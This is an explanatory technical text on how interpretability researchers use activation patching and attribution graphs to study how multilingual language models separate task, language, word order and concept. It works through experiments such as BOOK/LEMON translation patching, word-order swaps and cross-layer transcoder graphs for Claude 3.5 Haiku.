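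Activation patching can locate only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A donor prompt with the same sentence in Italian helps locate information about the language, while "The Louvre is in" helps locate information about the landmark. Neither helps locate the information that the sentence is about a place, because that information is the same in the copied activation and the one it replaces.

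### The BOOK and LEMON experiment

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied the method to translation in the smallest Llama 2. Their prompts had the same format as the "fleur" prompt, with five solved pairs. The donor prompt asked for BOOK to be translated from German to Italian, and the receiving prompt asked for LEMON from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last position, the opening quotation mark, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of four replies:

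| | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK | libro | 书 |
| LEMON | limone | 柠檬 |

For each reply, they counted every translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. This avoids a weakness of the original "fleur" experiment, which counted only one word per language. They also left out pairs of concepts whose words could start with the same token.

The results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with the model's 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31:

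| Patched layer | Most probable reply | Language from | Concept from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | receiving prompt | receiving prompt |
| about 12–16 | limone | donor prompt | receiving prompt |
| about 17–31 | libro | donor prompt | donor prompt |

"Limone" is the most informative result because neither prompt would normally produce it. An activation copied from layer 12 evidently carries the instruction to reply in Italian, but not yet the concept BOOK. The remaining layers take LEMON from the receiving prompt and express it in Italian. An activation copied from a few layers later also carries BOOK.

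To find out why patches before layer 12 had no effect, Dumas and colleagues built donor prompts that kept the layout but paired random words in random languages, so there was no task to work out. Copying activations from these prompts did no harm up to layer 11, which suggests that the last position holds nothing specific to the translation up to that point.

It does seem to hold some information about the prompt's layout. When the donor prompt contained only a label and a quotation mark, the correct reply became less likely from layer 4 onwards. Dumas and colleagues suggest that by then the model has normally encoded that the translated word goes after the quotation mark. Replacing the quotation marks in the random prompts with "@" signs did damage in the earliest layers but very little in layers 5 to 11, as if the model had converted both symbols into a similar position marker.

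The boundaries between the phases may look sharper than they are, because softmax turns a steady change in scores into a sudden change in probability. With two candidate words, if one starts 1 point behind, adding 2 to its score raises its probability from 27 to 73 per cent. If it starts 6 points behind, the same addition raises its probability only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between scores. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or how the prompt is altered could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

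The middle phase was also weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. In those models, the steps that determine the language probably overlap more with those that determine the concept.

### Instructions and words

These results are compatible with those from the logit lens, which showed the concept first, as the English word "flower", and the Chinese word only near the end. The lens shows when the activation starts to point towards a Chinese word. Patching can detect the instruction to reply in Chinese before then, because that instruction doesn't have to resemble any word.

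The three-coordinate toy model can produce both orders at once. Its coordinates stand for language, concept and context, and its vocabulary now needs a fourth token, 车 ("car"), with the row (2, −1, 0). Suppose the donor prompt asks for FLOWER in Chinese and the receiving prompt asks for CAR in English. Each run has three stages:

1. The context coordinate is 3 for a Chinese reply or −3 for an English one. The other coordinates are 0.
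2. Attention brings in the concept, which sets the concept coordinate to 1 for FLOWER or −1 for CAR.
3. The model adds a third of the context value to the language coordinate and resets the context to 0.

| Stage | Donor activation | Top token in the lens | Reply after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 3) | four-way tie | 车 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | flower | 花 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 花 | 花 |

Researchers using the lens and researchers using patching would reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept or the language comes first, and both would be right about what they measured. The lens would show "flower" at stage 2 and 花 at stage 3, suggesting that the concept comes first. With patching, the reply would switch to Chinese at stage 1 and to FLOWER at stage 2, suggesting that the language does.

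### Averaging a concept over several languages

The BOOK and LEMON results fit two accounts of translation. In one, the model represents BOOK separately from any language and then expresses it in Italian. In the other, the model has only a German version of BOOK and converts "Buch" to "libro" with a mapping specific to German and Italian.

None of the patches at the last position produced 书, the donor's concept in the receiving prompt's language. Dumas and colleagues then moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated, copying the activation of "Buch" to the position of the French word for "lemon". They patched one layer and every layer after it because the prompt's last position seems to collect the concept over several layers. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave 书 a high probability. They could therefore change either the concept or the language without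 changing the other.

Both accounts still allow this, because the model might have read a German version of BOOK and applied a German-to-Chinese mapping. The next experiment replaced the single donor activation with an average over several languages. The argument runs as follows:

1. If concept and language are separate, the activation for BOOK in language ℓ is z_BOOK + z_ℓ. Averaging over several languages gives z_BOOK plus the average of the language parts, so the concept survives.
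2. If they are entangled, "Buch", the Dutch "boek" and the Russian "книга" have different representations of BOOK. Their average need not represent any concept, and the mappings for different language pairs should interfere with one another.
3. Separate representations therefore predict that the model will still answer 书, while entangled ones predict that the probability of 书 will fall.

The donor prompts had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. The probability of 书 rose instead of falling. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging to a majority vote, because the other languages can correct a poor representation from one language.

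As a control, they averaged over five sets of solved examples for the same German-to-Italian translation. This brought no improvement, so using more donor runs doesn't explain the gain by itself. Averaging over languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

The averages were also useful for replies longer than one word. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that asked for dictionary definitions, Llama 2 defined the donor concept about as well as when it received the word normally, or better. They scored the definitions by using a separate language model to measure their similarity to BabelNet's.

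The experiment is strong evidence against a completely separate representation for each language, the extreme case described in the second premise. But representations that were mostly shared and slightly different in each language would also survive averaging, and Dumas and colleagues accept that subtler kinds of entanglement are possible. Another weakness is that one of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average for BOOK included an activation from a Chinese word for "book", which might have made 书 easier to produce.

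In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design. They studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and excluded English and both of the receiving prompt's languages from the average. For French-to-English translation, this left 42 donor language pairs. They tested 256 pairs of concepts and required the whole word to be correct, not just its first token.

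For most language pairs, inserting the average worked at least as well as asking for the donor concept in an ordinary prompt. The researchers followed training through 26 saved versions of the model, and the effect appeared early. The shared part of the representation evidently doesn't depend on including the output language in the average.

Körner and colleagues also examined the replies by hand and found that part of the improvement had little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Given an ordinary prompt, the model sometimes answered "avocado", but other languages use different words for the two, so averaging across them made the expected "attorney" more likely. Averaging also made the model less likely to copy the French "tour" unchanged rather than translate it as "tower". Something similar could have contributed to the gain in Llama 2, since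 some German words also have several meanings. These corrections still depend on a shared format, because averaging could not make "attorney" more likely if the activations for that meaning had nothing in common across the other languages.

### The English-centred alternative

In the equation above, z_BOOK is whatever the languages have in common, which need not be neutral between them. It could be a representation of the English word "book". Llama 2 might convert "Buch", "boek" and "книга" into that representation, then translate it into Chinese in its late layers. All the donor activations would then contain the English representation, and averaging would preserve it. Leaving English out of the donor prompts would not prevent this, because the conversion would happen inside the model.

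Körner and colleagues took donor activations from prompts in which EuroLLM only had to repeat an English word. If the shared format were English, these activations should be especially good examples of it. They gave the best results for English replies early in training. But for Chinese and Russian replies, they did no better than the average of the other languages, and sometimes did worse.

This counts against a purely English format, at least in EuroLLM, whose training data was half English for most of training and about a third English at the end. The comparison is a little uneven, because the English activation came from a single copying prompt and the average came from many translation prompts. Averaging may remove noise unrelated to language. In the Llama 2 control, averaging over more prompts in one language pair didn't help, which makes noise removal a less likely explanation, but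 Llama 2 is a different model.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that the late layers of a vision-language model can translate from an English starting point. While the model was answering questions about images in German, French or Chinese, the study added the vocabulary direction of an English noun to the residual stream at layer 26. The model named the object that the noun refers to, in the language of the question, in 75 per cent of cases on one task and 67 per cent on another.

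We would expect this if the model pivoted through English, but also if it used a language-neutral format. Adding the direction for "flower" would probably also strengthen the concept FLOWER, as it does in the toy model, and the later layers could use that concept rather than the English word.

### Word order as a separate choice

Translation often requires changing word order as well as vocabulary. French puts "green" after "car", while Dutch puts it before. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used such differences to test whether a model determines word order separately from the language.

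In the main example, the receiving prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and stops after "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture" ("car"). The donor prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and stops after "Ik zag de", so the next word should be "rode" ("red"). The paper calls these the base prompt and the plant prompt. They differ in language, concept and word order, so the next word has eight possible outcomes:

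| | Noun first, as in French | Adjective first, as in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| French, green car | voiture | verte |
| French, red chair | chaise | rouge |
| Dutch, green car | auto | groene |
| Dutch, red chair | stoel | rode |

In Llama 3 8B, patching the early layers left "voiture" ("car") as the most probable word. A patch at layer 14 changed it to "verte" ("green"), which is still French and about the green car, but puts the adjective first, as Dutch does. A patch at layer 17 produced "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and one at layer 19 produced "rode" (Dutch for "red"). The word order changed first, then the language, then the concept.

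The researchers repeated the test with two more models, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They used 197 noun phrases, 154 sentences that tested the order of verb and object, and 31 sentences with modal verbs such as "has to". For each model and dataset, they found the layer where patching most increased the probability of a word that matched only the donor's word order. They did the same for a word that matched the donor's order and language, and for one that matched all three properties.

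The sequence was the same in all nine combinations of model and dataset except Llama 3 on verb-object order, where word order and language both peaked at layer 14. These averages show where the effect is largest, not where the reply first changes, so the concept appears later than in the French–Dutch example. For Llama 3 on noun phrases, the peaks were at layers 14, 16 and 25.

The count of eight makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. Changing the word order alone raised the relevant word's probability by at most 0.10 in Llama 3 and Aya. In mGPT, the increase was 0.02 for noun phrases and rounded to zero for the other two datasets, so the layer where it peaked means little. Without mGPT, five of six combinations show the sequence. Even in Aya, the most probable word in the French–Dutch example changed order and language at the same layer.

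Another difficulty with the design is that the output language determines the word order throughout the data, so every Dutch donor prompt also has Dutch word order. "Verte" might therefore be an early effect of a Dutch signal strong enough to favour an adjective but too weak to change the word's language.

The researchers patched individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Head 25 in layer 14 of Llama 3 and head 0 in layer 15 of Aya each had an unusually large effect on word order. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest one also influenced the language.

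They then replaced the output of each model's most order-sensitive head with its average output for a different reply language. Vietnamese and French put the noun before the adjective, while German puts the adjective first. If the head carries word order, a French translation should change more when the average comes from German than when it comes from Vietnamese. If the head instead carries the choice of language, each average should push the reply towards the language it came from.

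The results mostly supported the word-order explanation. The balance between nouns and adjectives changed more when the two languages had different word orders, and the language of the reply hardly changed. But the effects were small, less consistent in Aya, and absent in Llama 3 and Aya when the receiving prompt asked for German. The head's average outputs were also no more similar for languages with the same word order, though cosine similarity can miss a small shared component. The experiment makes a separate word-order signal more plausible in Llama 3, but a dataset in which one language allows both orders would be a better test.

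The logit lens gave related results. When Llama 3 was about to write the French for "red apple", which starts with the noun "pomme", the lens showed the English noun "apple" in the intermediate layers. When the output was German, which puts the adjective first, it showed "red". So even the English readouts followed the word order of the output language. Patching layer 14 from a French run into a German one made the English noun more prominent in the lens, an effect that separate patching and lens experiments could not have shown.

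The lens showed no English words in the inner layers of mGPT, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages. A model can evidently translate without English readouts. The difference in training data is a likely reason they are absent, but mGPT is also much smaller than the other two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training data.

### Factual recall and the order of the steps

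Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, seem at first to find the opposite order from Dumas and colleagues. They studied factual prompts that give a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital of", and require the model to supply the object, Paris. They patched the last position, always with English donor prompts.

In one test, the donor prompt was "The capital of France is" and the receiving prompt was "The language spoken in Germany is". Patches in the middle layers often produced "Berlin". The copied activation supplied the relation "capital of", and the model applied it to Germany. Patches in later layers produced "Paris", which shows that by those layers the activation carried the complete answer.

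To find the layer at which the reply's language is set, they copied activations from "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In XGLM and the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, patching middle layers often produced "París", with the Spanish accent, so the relation came from the English prompt while the language stayed Spanish. When the two prompts had different subjects, patching slightly later layers switched the reply to English, and patching layers after those supplied the donor's answer. The activations therefore carried the relation first, then the language, and then the answer.

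Fierro and colleagues found that the relation, which specifies the fact to look up, arrived before the language, and they contrast this with the earlier finding that the language comes first. The two results are easier to reconcile if the relation is treated as part of the task. Both prompts in the BOOK and LEMON experiment asked for a translation, so patching between them could not show when the model registered the task. In both studies, the answer's identity arrived after the language.

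*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) also supports a distinction between the task and the output language. The researchers patched attention heads while models translated whole sentences, and they damaged the solved examples in the receiving prompt in two ways. Some prompts had correct translations in a mixture of languages, which hid the intended output language. Others had unrelated sentences in the right language, which hid that the task was translation.

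Fewer than 1 per cent of the heads made a large difference in either case, and mostly different heads repaired the two kinds of damage. Lasnier and colleagues then gave the models a sentence with no instruction or examples and added the average outputs of about 1 per cent of heads from each group. The models translated about as well as when the prompt named the task and languages. One group of heads carries the instruction to preserve the meaning, and the other the instruction to use a certain language. The results don't show where the meaning of the sentence itself is stored. All 20 translation directions also had English on one side.

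The order also depends on the model's design. Fierro and colleagues tested mT5, which processes the prompt with one network (an encoder) and generates the reply with another (a decoder). In the decoder, information about the relation and the language reached the last position at about the same layers. The decoder has access to the encoder's finished output at every layer, so it may not need to gather the two in sequence.

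A more serious disagreement concerns the language itself. Qian and Scherrer copied activations from translations that a model did well into translations of the same text that it did badly. They also tried activations from unrelated texts, to separate the effect of the content from that of the language. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, activations from translations into English switched most replies to English when patched in at layers 15 to 17. At layer 16, it made no difference whether the activations came from the same text or an unrelated one.

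The content appeared immediately afterwards, at layer 17. On a reading-comprehension task, patching from a matching text gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16, about chance, and 71 per cent at layer 17. Patching from other texts never did much better than chance. The choice of a specific language other than English appeared only at layer 24.

If models default to English before they settle the content, that would help explain why the lens shows English words first. But the finding that they choose other languages late conflicts with the BOOK and LEMON experiment, where Italian arrived before BOOK. The results might differ because the models differ or because one study used sentences and the other used words. Some of Qian and Scherrer's tests also involved closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, and a model may need more layers to tell these apart than to tell Italian from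 Chinese. Running their controls on the BOOK and LEMON prompts would help decide between these explanations.

### Position and timing

A patch can fail because it is applied at too late a layer, even if the activation contains the right information. When Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated, the method stopped working after layer 15. By then, attention had finished copying information from the word to the last position. The position of "Buch" may still have represented BOOK at layer 20, but replacing it there could no longer affect the reply. A drop in the effect therefore shows that attention has finished copying the concept, which hasn't necessarily disappeared from the word's position.

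The residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so a successful patch at the last position in layer 20 shows only that the information had arrived by then. An earlier layer may have supplied it. To find out which component did, researchers have to patch the outputs of individual attention heads or MLPs.

Patching components one at a time can miss some that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit in which two components must both be active. Copying either one from a successful run into a failing run does nothing, because the other still has its old value. Copying either one in the opposite direction breaks the circuit, which reveals that both matter. If either component is enough by itself, only copying from the successful run into the failing one reveals them. This is one reason to be cautious about the finding that no single head controlled word order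 in mGPT, since several heads may have to act together.

In a longer reply, the patch may be needed at more positions. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patching a small group of attention heads at only the first generated token changed the language of the reply in 78 per cent of cases on one task, and patching them at every token changed it in 88 per cent. A language signal can also be present at a position where changing it has no effect. Qian and Scherrer found sparse features in later layers that distinguished related output languages, but intervening at the last position of the prompt didn't change which language the model chose.

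### Unnatural activations

Patching can create combinations of activations that never occur in an ordinary run. After the patch at layer 12, Llama 2's last position carried an instruction to reply in Italian, while all the solved examples in the prompt were in Chinese. An average over five languages is even more unusual, because no prompt produces exactly that activation. The model might process such combinations through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

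Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen with a small artificial network. It divides inputs into class A and class B. The natural activations are:

- (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A
- (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B

The network has three hidden units and outputs "A" if any of them is active. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is zero or negative for all four natural activations, so this unit is never active on them.

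An experimenter who wants to turn B into A might add the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now has a value of 0.5, and the other two are inactive. The network outputs "A", as the experimenter predicted, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

Grant and colleagues measured how far several common interventions moved activations from their natural range, and found clear shifts in all of them. A shift is harmless for many purposes if it occurs in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, which may not be apparent from the reply alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and how Wu and colleagues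 responded by questioning how common this is.

The same paper reports a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. This is a reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible. The BOOK and LEMON prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, which makes the four outcomes easy to tell apart but the mixture less natural. For the "fleur" prompt, a researcher could change only 中文 and the solved Chinese words to Korean, or only "fleur" to "montagne", and check whether the language and the concept still arrive at the same layers.

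## Following the computation step by step with attribution graphs

Activation patching can show that an activation affects the reply, but not the steps in between. When a patch at layer 12 makes Llama 2 answer in Italian, the model still runs 19 more layers before producing the reply. An attribution graph maps these steps for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly the sparse features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature affects the others and the output.

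Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Sparse autoencoders don't show how the model computes one layer's features from the previous layer's, and much of that computation happens in the MLPs. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, built from sparse features. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input.

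In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x⁽ʲ⁾ is the residual stream at layer j, the feature strengths a⁽ʲ⁾ and the predicted MLP output ŷ⁽ʲ⁾ are

> a⁽ʲ⁾ = JumpReLU(W_enc⁽ʲ⁾ x⁽ʲ⁾)
>
> ŷ⁽ʲ⁾ = W_dec⁽¹→ʲ⁾ a⁽¹⁾ + W_dec⁽²→ʲ⁾ a⁽²⁾ + … + W_dec⁽ʲ→ʲ⁾ a⁽ʲ⁾

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and real MLP outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features off.

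The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases, on a test set that left out the easiest tokens.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features that each activated the next. The cross-layer version replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide steps that the model performs. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer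 graph could not show.

### Computing the edges

A transcoder that is wrong half the time would not reliably explain a particular reply, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct as fixed "error nodes". They also copy the attention weights and normalization factors from the original model's run on the prompt and hold them constant. On that prompt, the corrected version has exactly the same activations and token scores as the original model.

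Holding the attention weights and normalization denominators constant makes the connections between features linear. Suppose an attention head at the last position gives "petit" a weight of 0.3, and normalization divides the activation by 90. Both numbers could change with the activations in the model, but they stay fixed in the graph, so doubling the strength of a feature at "petit" doubles its contribution to the last position.

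The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

> edge = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of the source and wₛₜ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input. To find wₛₜ, the method takes the vectors that the source writes, carries them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and multiplies the result by the direction that the target reads. The calculation uses the Jacobian for this one prompt, with the non-linear parts held fixed, whereas the Jacobian lens averages over many prompts.

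The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. A toy graph with invented numbers illustrates this for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), which a model completes with "grand" ("large"). The graph has a SMALL feature with a strength of 4, a French feature with a strength of 3, and an output feature, "say LARGE", that promotes words for "large".

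| From | To | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL | say LARGE | 4 × 0.6 | 2.4 |
| error node 1 | say LARGE | fixed | 0.6 |
| say LARGE | "grand" | 3 × 1 | 3.0 |
| French | "grand" | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| error node 2 | "grand" | fixed | 0.5 |

The two edges into "say LARGE" add up to 3, so if its threshold is 1, the feature is active with a strength of 3. "Grand" then receives a total score of 5. A real graph would also have nodes for the tokens of the prompt, which activate SMALL and French.

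### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it to find the important ones. The pruning method takes the absolute value of each edge's weight and divides it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node. In the toy graph, "say LARGE" supplies 0.6 of the input to "grand", French supplies 0.3, and an error node supplies 0.1. SMALL supplies 0.8 of the input to "say LARGE".

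If A is the matrix of these shares, A² contains the influence of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

> B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. SMALL has no direct edge to "grand", but its influence through "say LARGE" is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is greater than the direct influence of French. The two error nodes have the least influence, at 0.12 and 0.1, so pruning would remove them first.

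By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output. They then remove the weakest of the remaining edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the share of the computation that the graph accounts for by about 20 per cent. The threshold is arbitrary and can greatly affect a graph's size. For one prompt about an acronym, an 80 per cent threshold left 55 nodes and a 95 per cent threshold left 236.

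In the last stage, researchers label each feature by hand, reading texts that activate it and looking at the tokens it promotes. They then manually group features that seem to have the same role into "supernodes", which are the boxes in the published diagrams. This grouping makes the graphs readable, but another researcher could reasonably group the features differently.

### Testing a path

An attribution graph describes how the transcoder reproduces the reply, but the original model may reach the same reply in another way. Researchers therefore treat a path in the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

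The toy graph predicts that turning SMALL off would lower the input to "say LARGE" from 3 to 0.6. That is below the feature's threshold, so "say LARGE" would also turn off, and the score of "grand" would fall from 5 to 2. Subtracting only the contribution of SMALL would give 2.6 instead. Even when every edge is correct, the graph is exact only for the original run, because a change can push a feature across its threshold.

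Changing a cross-layer feature in a real model is difficult because the feature writes to many layers, and a change at the early layers may already have affected the later layers. Changing the feature's output at those later layers as well could then count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a range of layers and fixing the MLP outputs there at the values they should have after the change. The layers after that range run normally.

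This procedure guarantees some results in advance. If the graph contains an edge from SMALL to "say LARGE" within the fixed layers, reducing SMALL must reduce "say LARGE", because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. The test is informative about effects further along, especially the effect on the reply, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important check.

Across 20 prompts, a feature's calculated influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence that the edges usually correspond to real effects. But Ameisen and colleagues held attention constant during their interventions as well, so these tests could not reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

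### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt was

> Le contraire de "petit" est "

To answer, the model needs an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (SMALL) and an output language. These correspond to the task, concept and language in the "fleur" prompt, except that the operation here changes the meaning instead of preserving it.

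The three graphs had a similar structure. In the French graph, early layers combined the tokens of "contraire" ("opposite") and activated features for opposites that also respond to the concept in other languages. Features at "petit" represented small size. At the last position, features for LARGE promoted "grand". In parallel, features that recognise an opening quotation mark in French text supported a French reply.

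The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active without having much influence on the reply, so the first count measures how much of the representation the languages share, and the second comes closer to measuring how much of the computation they share.

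Neither number is an estimate for the whole model, because the 27 features came from groups already identified as multilingual. The second may also be too low, because a feature that barely passes the pruning threshold in French and barely misses it in Chinese counts as a difference, even if its role is nearly the same in both languages.

### Swapping the operation, operand and language

The researchers then tried to change each ingredient while keeping the other two the same. In each case, they suppressed one group of features and activated another group from a different prompt.

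| Change | Where | Source of the new features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite to synonym | last position, middle layers | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | synonym of "small" in the original language |
| SMALL to HOT | the word for "small", early layers | English prompt asking for the opposite of "hot" | opposite of "hot" in the original language |
| Output language | last position, first few layers | prompt in the new language | opposite of "small" in the new language |

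The first two results are the best evidence that languages share a mechanism. The synonym and HOT features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese, where the model replied with a suitable word in the same language. If each language had its own mechanism for opposites, the English features should not have worked in the other two.

This goes further than the BOOK and LEMON experiment, in which Dumas and colleagues copied whole activations. A whole activation contains all the model's information at that position, so a successful patch doesn't show which part mattered. Here the researchers changed a small group of features that they had labelled before they saw the results.

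However, the operation swap changed the reply only when the synonym features were about four times as strong as on the prompt they came from, and the main experiment made them six times as strong. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits the idea that the features have the same role in each. But such strong activations may work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, as in the small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the extra strength makes up for parts of the mechanism that the selected features don't capture.

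The swap also showed that the synonym and antonym features have opposite effects on the reply. Yet the direction that each synonym feature reads has a positive dot product with the direction that every antonym feature reads, so the two groups respond to somewhat similar inputs. A researcher who compared only these directions could have concluded that the two groups do much the same thing.

### Feature overlap in translated paragraphs

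Three short prompts can't show how common shared features are. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated

> overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

For example, if 300 features are active on a French paragraph, 300 on its Chinese translation, and 150 on both, the overlap is 150 / 450, or 0.33. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. If an unrelated pair shared only 60 features, its overlap would be 60 / 540, or 0.11, and most of the 0.33 would come from the shared content.

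Features at the beginning and end of the network were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped much more between translations. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Shared spelling is therefore an unlikely explanation, though numbers and foreign names could still contribute, since they carry over into a translation but not into an unrelated paragraph.

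The measure also depends on the dictionary of features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder might show less overlap in the same model.

### English as the default output

The three graphs were similar in the middle, but English had an advantage near the output. The shared "say LARGE" features often had stronger direct edges to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese replies relied more on additional features that each promote a word in a particular language.

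English quotation marks also worked differently from French and Chinese ones. The features that detect them acted mainly by suppressing other features that would have suppressed the English word "large". Their direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English was weak and mixed. One quotation-mark feature, for instance, had its strongest negative edge to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages and makes it less likely in other languages, especially English. If the English word would normally score 5 and the Romance-language feature subtracts 2, turning that feature off restores the score to 5, so the model can favour English without adding anything.

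This mechanism would be easy to overlook because attribution graphs normally include only active features. If the English quotation mark turns the Romance-language feature off completely, the feature will be missing from the English graph unless a researcher thinks to add it.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using *circuit-tracer*, the free software library they released for making attribution graphs. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), the model normally continues with "baloncesto" ("basketball"). The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to minus two times their original strength, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball.

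They had not activated any English features, so the result fits the idea that English is the default. But they had labelled the suppressed group "Spanish / non-English text", and giving these features a negative strength may push the model towards English. Setting them to zero would better test what the model does when nothing indicates a language.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's middle layers use multilingual features and that English is its default output. Researchers dispute whether such a model can be said to think in English, but English's advantage in Lindsey and colleagues' measurements was mostly in how shared features connect to words.

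### Models trained on different language mixtures

To find out whether the shared features depend on English, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) varied the share of English in the training data, which can't be done with Haiku. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, they trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text, and the other four languages had equal shares of the rest. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 177 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with about 68 million on simple stories. They also trained a 12-layer model on only the four other languages and examined Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model from Meta.

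The transcoders for these models were trained on equal amounts of activation data from each of the five languages. This reduces the bias towards English that affected Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoders.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text sequences that activated it in each language. If p_l is the share of those sequences in language l, the normalized entropy score is

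> H = −(Σ p_l log p_l) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Suppose 40 per cent of a feature's activity is in French, 40 per cent in German and 20 per cent in Arabic. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.322 = 1.055. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives a score of about 0.66. A feature divided equally between two languages scores 0.43.

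The researchers calculated this score from the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly, and also from a broader sample. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the proportion of English in the training data. The model trained without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. So a shared middle stage can develop without any English, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it always consists of English representations. The shared features could still lean towards English in models trained mostly on English.

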